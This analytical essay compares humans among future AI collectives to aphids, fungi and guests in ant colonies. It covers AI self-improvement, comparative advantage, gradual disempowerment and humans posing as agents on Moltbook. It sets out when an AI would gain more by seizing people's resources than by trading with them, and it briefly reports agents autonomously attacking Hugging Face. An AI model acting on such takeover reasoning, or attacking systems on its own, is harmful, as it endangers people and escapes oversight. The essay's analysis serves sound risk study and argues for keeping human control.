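Ants keep aphids for their sugar and fungi for food. Humans could have a similar place among AI collectives if those collectives needed something that people provide. This kind of outsider, a tended partner, doesn't have to pass as a member, but it is safe only as long as its hosts benefit from keeping it.

### Butler's machines

This idea is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. In the letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals and would one day rule the world, and that humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

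Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and above all make new ones. He compared people's position to that of livestock, which he thought people treated well on the whole. He claimed that people had made animals happier by eating meat.

Depending on a weaker party gives the stronger one a reason to keep it alive, but doesn't guarantee good treatment. A farmer who needs hens may still earn more by keeping them in cages.

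Butler also thought the machines' dependence on people would last only until their "reproductive organs" had developed. He noted that machines were already helping to make machines, and that people had every reason to take this further, though he thought the end result was very far off. He finished by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

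It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. In 1865 he published a reply to his own letter, calling it a mistake to treat machines as living rivals. He now described them as extra limbs of the human body, a view that rules out their keeping humans as livestock.

Butler returned to the first view in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise within the novel, asks whether man might become "a sort of parasite upon the machines" and then suggests "An affectionate machine-tickling aphid". The image is a little muddled, because ants tickle aphids to get honeydew, but Butler's human is an aphid that does the tickling. A tended aphid also provides honeydew to its keepers, while a parasite provides nothing to its host.

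### What AI still needs from people

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, a fairly literal counterpart to Butler's condition about reproduction. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) gives figures from inside Google DeepMind for September 2026. AI made 91.3% of the code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (bundles of changes that developers submit for inclusion) counted as fully autonomous, meaning people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people still had to set the direction, make corrections or rewrite important parts.

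Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, also found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from start to finish, and that people were still involved in the parts it was automating.

The 88% figure measures how often people take part, so it may overstate how often AI needs them. An engineer may give a third instruction that the AI could have managed without, and a company may keep people involved for safety. But the figure covers only code. Huxiu points out that a large model also needs months of training, gigawatts of power, and data centres that take years to build. People still do most of that building.

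AI's dependence on people is shrinking, though. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This means that AI helps to design, train and debug its successors.

An outside assessment of Anthropic found something similar. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evaluation group METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Readers can't check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted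 evidence had several plausible interpretations (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

AI agents can also hire people for jobs that need a body. In February, *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) described a new website for this. By December, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. Its suggested tasks include inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package and standing on a busy corner with a sign. But these are profiles rather than jobs, and the site also invites human customers, so the number is better evidence that many people want such work than that AI agents need them to do it.

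Some of the work people do for AI may also make them easier to replace. Komando (2026) explains in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* that robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, so companies buy footage of people's hands at work. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports a similar scheme, in which wearable sensors record repair work so that robots can learn it. Aphids that supply ants with honeydew are safer in this respect, because the ants don't learn to make it themselves.

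### Why people don't trade with ants

Even if AI became much more powerful than people, it might still trade with them. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing worth buying, and if they did, people could simply take it. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) agrees that people don't trade with ants but disputes this explanation.

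Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending tiny cracks or chasing pests off crops, but nobody can force them to do it. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. She allows $5 so that the job pays better than foraging. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. She estimates from how fast meat ants strip a carcass that a colony could remove about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

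People and ants could both gain from such a deal, but people can't tell ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. Even a message as simple as "leave this house and we won't kill you" would help both sides. AI and people can already talk to each other, so Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trade with ants won't apply to trade between AI and people.

One objection is that ants lack understanding as well as language. An ant that could talk still couldn't search a pipe for leaks if it didn't know what a leak was. Grace partly allows for this, since she says ants may lack the concepts and memory to keep an agreement. People might be just as unable to understand what a far more capable AI wanted from them.

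But a worker doesn't need to understand everything its employer does. Dogs herd sheep and sniff out drugs without knowing why anyone wants this, and people understand far more than dogs. People bred and trained dogs for these jobs, though, and never had to reach an agreement with them. An AI that could shape people in the same way would have less need to bargain with them.

Ants' own partnerships also suggest that being kept depends less on being able to talk than it might seem. Ants protect aphids in exchange for sugar, and the two communicate with little more than taps, kicks and scent. Language would let people and AI reach an agreement in minutes, where ants and aphids needed many generations of evolution, but it wouldn't make either side keep to the agreement.

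The more serious objection is that an AI able to build whatever machines it needed might do everything more cheaply itself. Talking ants would be useful to people partly because people can't build robots that small and cheap. Grace partly accepts the objection. She thinks people will at some point be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people. But AI could become very powerful before it does everything better than people, and until then people might keep a number of niche jobs.

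### Comparative advantage

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Economists call the reason comparative advantage: what matters is how much of one thing each side gives up to make another. In an invented example, an AI and a person each work ten hours a day and need both computer programs and repairs:

| | Programs per hour | Repairs per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
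| AI | 20 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

Each repair costs the AI five programs that it could have written in the same time, but costs the person only one. Suppose the person does nothing but repairs and sells four of them to the AI for 12 programs:

| | Without trade | With trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 160 programs, 8 repairs | 168 programs, 8 repairs |
| Person | 5 programs, 5 repairs | 12 programs, 6 repairs |

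Both end up with more. Some people conclude from this that humans will always have work, however capable AI becomes.

The calculation only compares trading with leaving each other alone, however. It leaves out the possibility that the stronger side takes what the weaker side has. The AI in the example gains eight programs a day from trade, which it could write in 24 minutes. If the land and energy that support the person could run the AI for one more hour a day, taking them would bring it 20 programs. Trade is the better choice for the AI only if

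G + C > R

where G is its gain from trade over some period, C is what it would cost to take the person's resources, and R is what those resources would bring in. Over one day, G is 8 and R is 20, so C has to be more than 12. Over 100 days, it has to be more than 1,200. A seizure happens once but pays off every day afterwards, so resistance or legal penalties that would deter a short-sighted AI might not deter one that planned far ahead.

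Human groups, too, have seized property from their trading partners. European colonists bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for centuries and took most of their land.

The example also assumes that the AI has only ten hours a day, but companies can run many copies of it. If an hour of AI work costs 40 cents, the AI can do a repair for 10 cents. Nobody will then pay a person more than 10 cents for a repair, so a person who does ten a day will earn at most one dollar. Comparative advantage implies that hiring the person is worthwhile at some wage, but that wage may not be enough to live on.

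A shortage of chips and electricity would slow this down, because each hour of AI work would cost more and a person's repairs would be worth more. But people also need electricity, and land to grow food, so they would bid against AI for some of the same things.

### What peaceful relations in nature can show

Some optimists argue from nature as a whole instead of from trade, pointing out that powerful species seldom set out to destroy weaker ones. People and honeybees benefit from each other. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and people hardly notice plankton. Similarly, they argue, a powerful AI whose goals differed from ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

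The optimists accept that cooperation might well mean AI farming people, but they don't regard that as a catastrophe, since a house cat arguably has an easier life than a wild one. They also argue that greater power makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction, so it is no reason to expect more destruction than already occurs in nature.

The examples show that a large difference in power need not lead to extermination, but it is much harder to estimate from them how likely extermination is. Most pairs of species live peacefully because they never meet or because they want different things. The more relevant cases are those where a powerful species wants the land or food that a weaker one lives on, as when people clear a forest. People usually have nothing against the animals there, but many of the animals die anyway.

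The peaceful relations that biologists can observe today are the ones that lasted. Cases where a stronger species wiped out a weaker one tend to be missing from what they observe. Many lasting relations also took a very long time to develop, as both sides evolved in response to each other. People can't evolve as fast as companies can release new AI models, though they can change their laws and habits.

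A relationship can also be stable for a species even if it is terrible for individual members. People have not wiped out mosquitoes, but they kill huge numbers of them.

Power may make every option easier, but not by the same amount. An AI that learned to run its own power stations would gain less from cooperating with people and lose less from a conflict with them. We can't tell from the average over all species which effect would be larger.

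### Humans as aphids or as a crop

Aphids and farmed fungi allow a closer comparison with humans, because how ants treat them depends on things we can check: what they provide, whether the ants have alternatives, and who controls where the aphids and fungi live and how they reproduce.

| | Aphids | Leafcutters' fungus | Humans, in relation to today's AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they provide | Sugar | Food | Direction, physical work, power, training data and money |
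| Whether their keepers have alternatives | Often | Only other domesticated fungi | For a growing share of tasks |
| Who controls where they live | Partly the ants | The ants | Humans |
| Who controls their reproduction | Partly the ants | Largely the ants | Humans |

At present, people decide where AI models run, which ones to copy and which to switch off, so humans are closer to the ants in this comparison and AI is closer to the crop.

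For humans to become tended partners, AI collectives would have to gain control while they still needed people. If that need ended first, they might never benefit from tending people. The order of events therefore matters, but the figures from Google DeepMind and Anthropic cover only how much AI still needs people.

Being productive wouldn't be enough to protect people if AI collectives could easily get the same things elsewhere. Ants that had plenty of honey ate aphids that could still have given them honeydew. Similarly, a programmer's skill would offer no protection once AI could write the same program for a few cents.

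People could last longer as suppliers of things that only people can provide. One example is their opinion on which of several designs is better, which RentAHuman already offers. Another is their legal right to own property or sign a contract. But companies want to know which design people prefer mainly because people have money to spend, and a signature is useful only while courts enforce it. Both roles therefore depend on people keeping economic and legal power in other ways.

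Leafcutter ants can't found a new colony without taking their fungus along, and this protects the fungus. People would probably lack that protection, because an AI collective could copy itself to a new data centre without taking any people. The collective would have a similar reason to protect people only if the new site needed them to run it.

A kept species can also suffer heavy losses, as cloned aphids do. People are not clones, and few would accept such losses just because the population did better on average. So the fact that a tended species thrives is weak evidence that humans should want to be one.

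### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose the protection of being needed through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers, even if AI never deliberately takes control.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and states serve people as well as they do. People influence these institutions openly, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to function, which the researchers think may matter even more. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even autocratic governments need some popular support.

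If AI took over most of this work, the need would shrink. In an invented example, a state collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from ordinary people, and could hardly survive without those people. Later, ordinary people still pay 80 units, but AI companies pay 400. The state could then lose all the taxes from ordinary people and keep 83% of its income from these two sources.

A state that doesn't depend on its citizens for revenue has less to lose by neglecting them. Ants with another source of sugar are in a similar position, though they may go further and eat the insects that supplied them.

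Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay as rich as they are now, or get richer through investments or government payments, while AI makes more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all say in the economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which others feed and house for purposes the animals don't understand. Butler also compared future humans to livestock, but expected them to be happy.

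Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice at first, because incomes might still be rising. It could also lead to absolute disempowerment, because people living on government payments would be relying on a government that no longer needs them.

Companies would have strong reasons to go along with the change even if their managers disliked it. A firm that insisted on human decisions could lose business to a faster and cheaper rival. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over. This is a little like parasitic ants losing genes for tasks their hosts did for them. People can relearn a skill more easily than an ant lineage can regain a gene, but a country with no experienced engineers might need decades to train new ones.

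The need for people's work can't be the only thing that protects them, because states support pensioners and severely disabled people who do little or no paid work. Some of this support comes from voters who expect to grow old or have relatives in need, and some probably comes from moral conviction, which could outlast the economic reason for protecting people. It is uncertain how well such support would hold up if nearly everyone needed it and few people had any economic power.

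In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the process worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and this has changed the course of past technologies. People could react strongly before AI can replace most workers, just because they expect that it will be able to. Jedlička therefore thinks a smooth decline is unlikely and expects conflicts, reversals and differences between countries.

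This is a good objection to any forecast of steady decline, but a weaker one to the claim that people lose influence as institutions need them less. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken, because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who withhold their work have leverage only while someone needs it. Electricians could shut down a data centre today by going on strike, but not if robots maintained it.

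## Whether humans could pass as members, be ignored or be used up

If AI collectives stopped needing people, people might pass as members, as many ant guests do, or the collectives might ignore them or use them up. People have already tried to pass as members on a small scale, on Moltbook, a website for AI agents.

### Humans on a network for agents

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit, on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents may post, comment and vote there, but people may watch. The agents soon became famous for discussing whether they were conscious, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete.

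It was hard to tell how much of this came from agents. Desmarais reports in *AI or human?* that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. According to Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz said there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Peter Girnus, an American product manager, says he posed as an agent and wrote a viral manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans".

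A person can openly own 88 agents, so the 17,000 accounts don't show that 17,000 people were posing as agents. Many of the agents probably never did anything. The site had 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 active agents in more than 4 million posts.

People can influence an agent's posts without pretending to be an agent. An owner writes files that set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, which is why *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". An owner can also tell the agent to post something right away. A person poses as a member only if they write the post themselves and pass it off as the agent's.

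These cases look alike from the outside. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Best Of Moltbook* describes attempts to trace posts back to the agents' owners. One owner wouldn't talk about it. In another case, an old Reddit comment by the owner supported the agent's story but didn't show who had written the post.

### What the timing of posts can show

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from agent activity by timing. Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, started from the fact that Moltbook agents normally wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, and then decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post breaks this rhythm. Li measured how irregular each agent's posts were with the coefficient of variation:

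coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

In an invented example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours average 4 hours and give 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also average 4 hours but give 1.44. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced, and published two versions of the results within five days:

| | 7 February | 12 February |
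| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents in the data | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Agents with enough posts to classify | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The later version covers more days, requires five posts per agent instead of three and leaves out the timing of comments. These changes raised the human-influenced share by half, so the result depends a good deal on the method. The later version also excludes 82% of the agents because they posted too little.

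A more basic problem is that Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on. In the first version, Li found that promotional language and throwaway owner accounts became more common as timing became more irregular. In the revision, Li found no clear link between timing and either the content or the owners' accounts.

That left one main check, a shutdown of the site, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. It is weak evidence because the revision describes it inconsistently. The revision reports in one place that human-influenced agents came back first and in another that scheduled agents did. It also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although its start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

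Automated accounts can also have irregular timing. *Form Without Function* (2026) looked at 100 of the busiest agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them. One of the 100 had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, too short for a human. The study counted comments as well as posts, so it isn't a direct test of Li's method.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two timing tests to 10,659 agents matched to their owners. A measure like Li's flagged 20.1% as human-influenced, and a test combining several timing features flagged 8.8%. The study notes that owners can change their agents' schedules.

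Li goes further and concludes that people drove most of the content that made Moltbook famous. Part of the evidence is that none of the six best-known topics started with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify the first poster for only four of the six. Only 15.3% of the classified agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include none that were autonomous about half the time.

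The drop in anti-human posts, from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, is better evidence. It may have happened because the posts depended on people who didn't bother to reconnect, but the novelty could also have worn off.

So some people very probably passed as agents, but nobody knows how many. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), both from the following months, could not rule out human authors in their data either.

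In February, Moltbook added a test meant to keep humans out, but *When Agents Talk* reports that people still got past the site's agent verification and posted spam. Meta bought the site in March (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). The Decoder quotes Meta's Vishal Shah, who valued the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Moltbook was still running under Meta in December.

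Moltbook shows that people can pass as agents where the checks are weak. It is much weaker evidence of whether AI collectives would want to keep people out, because the rule against humans came from the site's human founder. Moltbook is also a rather loose collective. Li found that agents reciprocated only about 1% of comment links, compared with 20–30% in human social networks.

### Membership tests for ants and for agents

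Ants judge membership mainly by scent, but AI agents could use several other tests:

| Test | Who could pass | What would end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colony scent, among ants | A guest that makes the scent or takes it from the ants | Losing contact with the colony, for a guest that takes it |
| Credential | Anyone who holds a valid one | The issuer cancels it |
| Conversation | A good imitator, or a person whose AI writes the messages | The judges improve |
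| Record of behaviour | A person who acts like an agent for a long time | Behaviour that doesn't fit the record |
| Speed | A person only with the help of software | The software falls behind |

A credential, such as a digital key, doesn't wear off as a borrowed scent does. But its issuer can cancel it everywhere at once, whereas a guest that one ant detects may still get past the next. Meta's registry also changes what a credential proves, because if every agent needs a human owner to answer for it, the human is part of the credential and doesn't need to pose as an agent.

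Conversation is probably a weak test of whether someone is a human or an AI. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people judged the model GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of games when it had instructions to play a character. In that experiment an AI was passing as a human rather than the reverse, but the result shows how much a good imitator can do with text alone.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test that is closer to an ant's problem. A model has to decide whether it is talking to a copy of itself or to an imitator. The imitator may first question a real copy for any length of time, a bit like the parasitic ant queens that pick up the scent of a few host workers before entering the nest. A person could try this too, but would have to reproduce the model's habits sentence after sentence.

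*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models can identify the human speaker in each of 557 pairs of conversations. But those humans were trying to seem human, so a model that did well might still miss a person imitating an AI.

A long record of behaviour would be harder to fake. Software can easily log everything an agent has done. To build up such a record, a person would have to do what agents do at close to their speed, and would need an AI to do it.

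In practice, people could pass most of these tests only through AI that works for them, much as the beetle *Nymphister kronaueri* travels with army ants by holding on to a worker. They could do this for as long as they controlled the AI and could afford to run it. A collective might also tolerate some impostors, as ant colonies can when stricter checks would shut out too many of their own members, but it would have less reason to do so if credentials were accurate.

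Passing as an AI agent online would protect only a person's account, even if the disguise were perfect. The person would still have a body that needs food, water and somewhere to live, whereas an ant guest's scent protects its body from ants that might otherwise kill it.

### Being ignored

An AI collective that wanted nothing from people and had nothing against them could still harm them as a side effect of using land, energy or water.

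Guests in ant colonies often do well when the ants ignore them, partly because guests and ants need much the same food and shelter. AI needs chips, electricity and cooling, but not farmland or breathable air, so AI collectives that arranged the world to suit themselves could make it a bad place for people without any malice. This is the best argument for treating indifference as a serious risk.

The usual reply is that an AI collective would have to give up very little to spare people. If people needed 1% of the energy available to it, even a slight concern for them would be enough for it to leave them that 1%. This is a good reply if the AI has some concern for people, but not if it is entirely indifferent. Competition could also be a problem, since a collective that left land and energy unused might lose out to one that took them.

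For now, people have a better protection because they own the land and the power stations and can enforce their ownership. An indifferent AI would have to respect that ownership for as long as people could make the AI worse off for violating it.

Automated systems can already harm people without anyone intending it. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI. This small case resembles a worker ant attacking her own nestmate. But Meta chose to use the system and can change it, so the case is better evidence about how a company treats its users than about what an independent AI collective would do.

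### Being used up

People would be prey if AI collectives deliberately exploited them for money, data or labour and had no interest in whether they recovered. A tended partner also gives something up, but its keepers have a reason to sustain it.

People might be used up because they have things worth taking, and AI agents can approach huge numbers of them with little effort and then move on. Suppose a person has $50,000 in savings and would pay an honest agent $3,000 a year for 20 years. An agent that could count on keeping the customer would do better to be honest and earn $60,000. But if a rival agent is likely to empty the account next year, the first agent gains more by taking the savings now. The *Eublemma* moth caterpillars that share a weaver ant colony compete in much the same way.

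Moltbook had plenty of exploitation, but people seem to have been behind much of it. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li had collected by 5 February, and Li attributes them to human operators using scripts. The share of promotional posts rose from 20% before the shutdown to 28% just after it. This is evidence that people will use agents to exploit others, but not that agents would do so on their own.

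Data can leak without any deliberate exploitation. *Behavioral Transfer* found signs that agents carry their owners' behaviour into their posts, even after excluding agents that people might have been controlling directly. So an owner might reveal things through an agent that they would never have posted themselves.

One reply is that prey must have something the predator wants, so humans would probably stop being prey once AI collectives could supply themselves. Until then, banks, courts and police can make exploitation harder. But people with nothing left to take wouldn't necessarily be safe, since the collectives might then ignore them.

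### What good care would look like

None of these positions involves a stronger party that wants to help. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, considers that possibility by reversing the comparison. He supposes that ants had somehow got humans to serve them. The humans have to do what the ants want in the ants' own terms, because people usually think of AI alignment as telling AI systems what matters and keeping some control over the result.

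Conitzer then writes seven short memoirs by such humans:

| | What the humans do | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but never study the world | Ants die of a disease nobody understands |
| 2 | Farm anteaters and release them near colonies, because killing them is satisfying | The ants would be better off without humans |
| 3 | Study disease in their free time, but help only with the old tasks | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
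| 4 | Give the ants information but never act | The ants can't understand what a disease is |
| 5 | Act on what they know, but only in ways the ants would recognise | They can turn infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
| 6 | Do anything except change the ants' nests and surroundings | The ants are safe, but can never spread to other planets |
| 7 | Try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything | The question may have no answer |

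Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory. The sixth seems best for a species that mainly wants to survive, and he accepts that some people might settle for it. But he worries about a universe full of humans who all work to protect one species on one planet.

Conservationists brought the large blue butterfly back to Britain, an actual case of a stronger party caring for a much weaker one. The butterfly didn't need to understand what they were doing. But they also chose the goal, and Conitzer wouldn't count that as alignment because the weaker party had no say. Most people want more from life than the survival of their species, and they would want a say in the goal.

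Several of the memoirs depend on the ants being unable to understand what is happening to them. People are better placed, since a patient can agree to take an antifungal without knowing how it works, and can ask another doctor first. Conitzer considers the possibility that people could go on judging AI's plans this way, with a lot of effort and help, but he sees no grounds for confidence, noting that after a century people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. His argument is about AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and it applies less to AI short of that.

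### Where the comparison with ants fails

Conitzer also admits that the analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, because humans and ants both evolved, while people make AI. Some of the biological evidence therefore applies poorly to AI.

Guests and ants have adapted to each other over millions of years, and neither can change quickly. But Moltbook added a new entry test within weeks, so the long survival of ant mimics is no reason to think that human mimics of AI would last. In both cases, though, passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the next. *Myrmica* foragers, for example, carry *P. rebeli* caterpillars into nests where the nurses later kill them.

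Ants also don't consider whether their colony should keep feeding a beetle, and they can't explain to one another how they caught an impostor. AI agents could do both. That would make disguises riskier, but agents could also keep promises to people or care about them for their own sake, and the ant cases don't show how likely this is. Even agents that can reason might not reason together. On Moltbook, about 94% of the comments that Li studied were direct replies to posts, with little discussion beyond that.

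The biggest difference is that people build, own and regulate AI systems, whereas a beetle can't redesign the ants it lives with. Moltbook's agents regularly fetched instructions from the site and followed them, so their safety depended on whoever ran it, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) describes how OpenAI changed its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring after its agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Newton also notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail, so outsiders partly depended on its willingness to share it.

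Humans are therefore not one group of outsiders. Someone who owns thousands of agents is in a very different position from someone whose account an AI system deletes by mistake. For the near future, it may be more useful to ask how the people who control AI collectives will treat everyone else.

Only three conclusions from ant colonies also apply to humans among AI collectives, because they don't depend on evolution or on how ants think. A host that tolerates an outsider may not value it, so the outsider can lose its place when the test for membership changes. Being ignored is safe only if the stronger party maintains the conditions that the weaker one needs. An exploiter that can easily find another host has little reason to limit the harm it does to the current one. These are reasons for people to keep control of AI systems and of the resources people need to live, but they don't show how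 likely any of the outcomes is.
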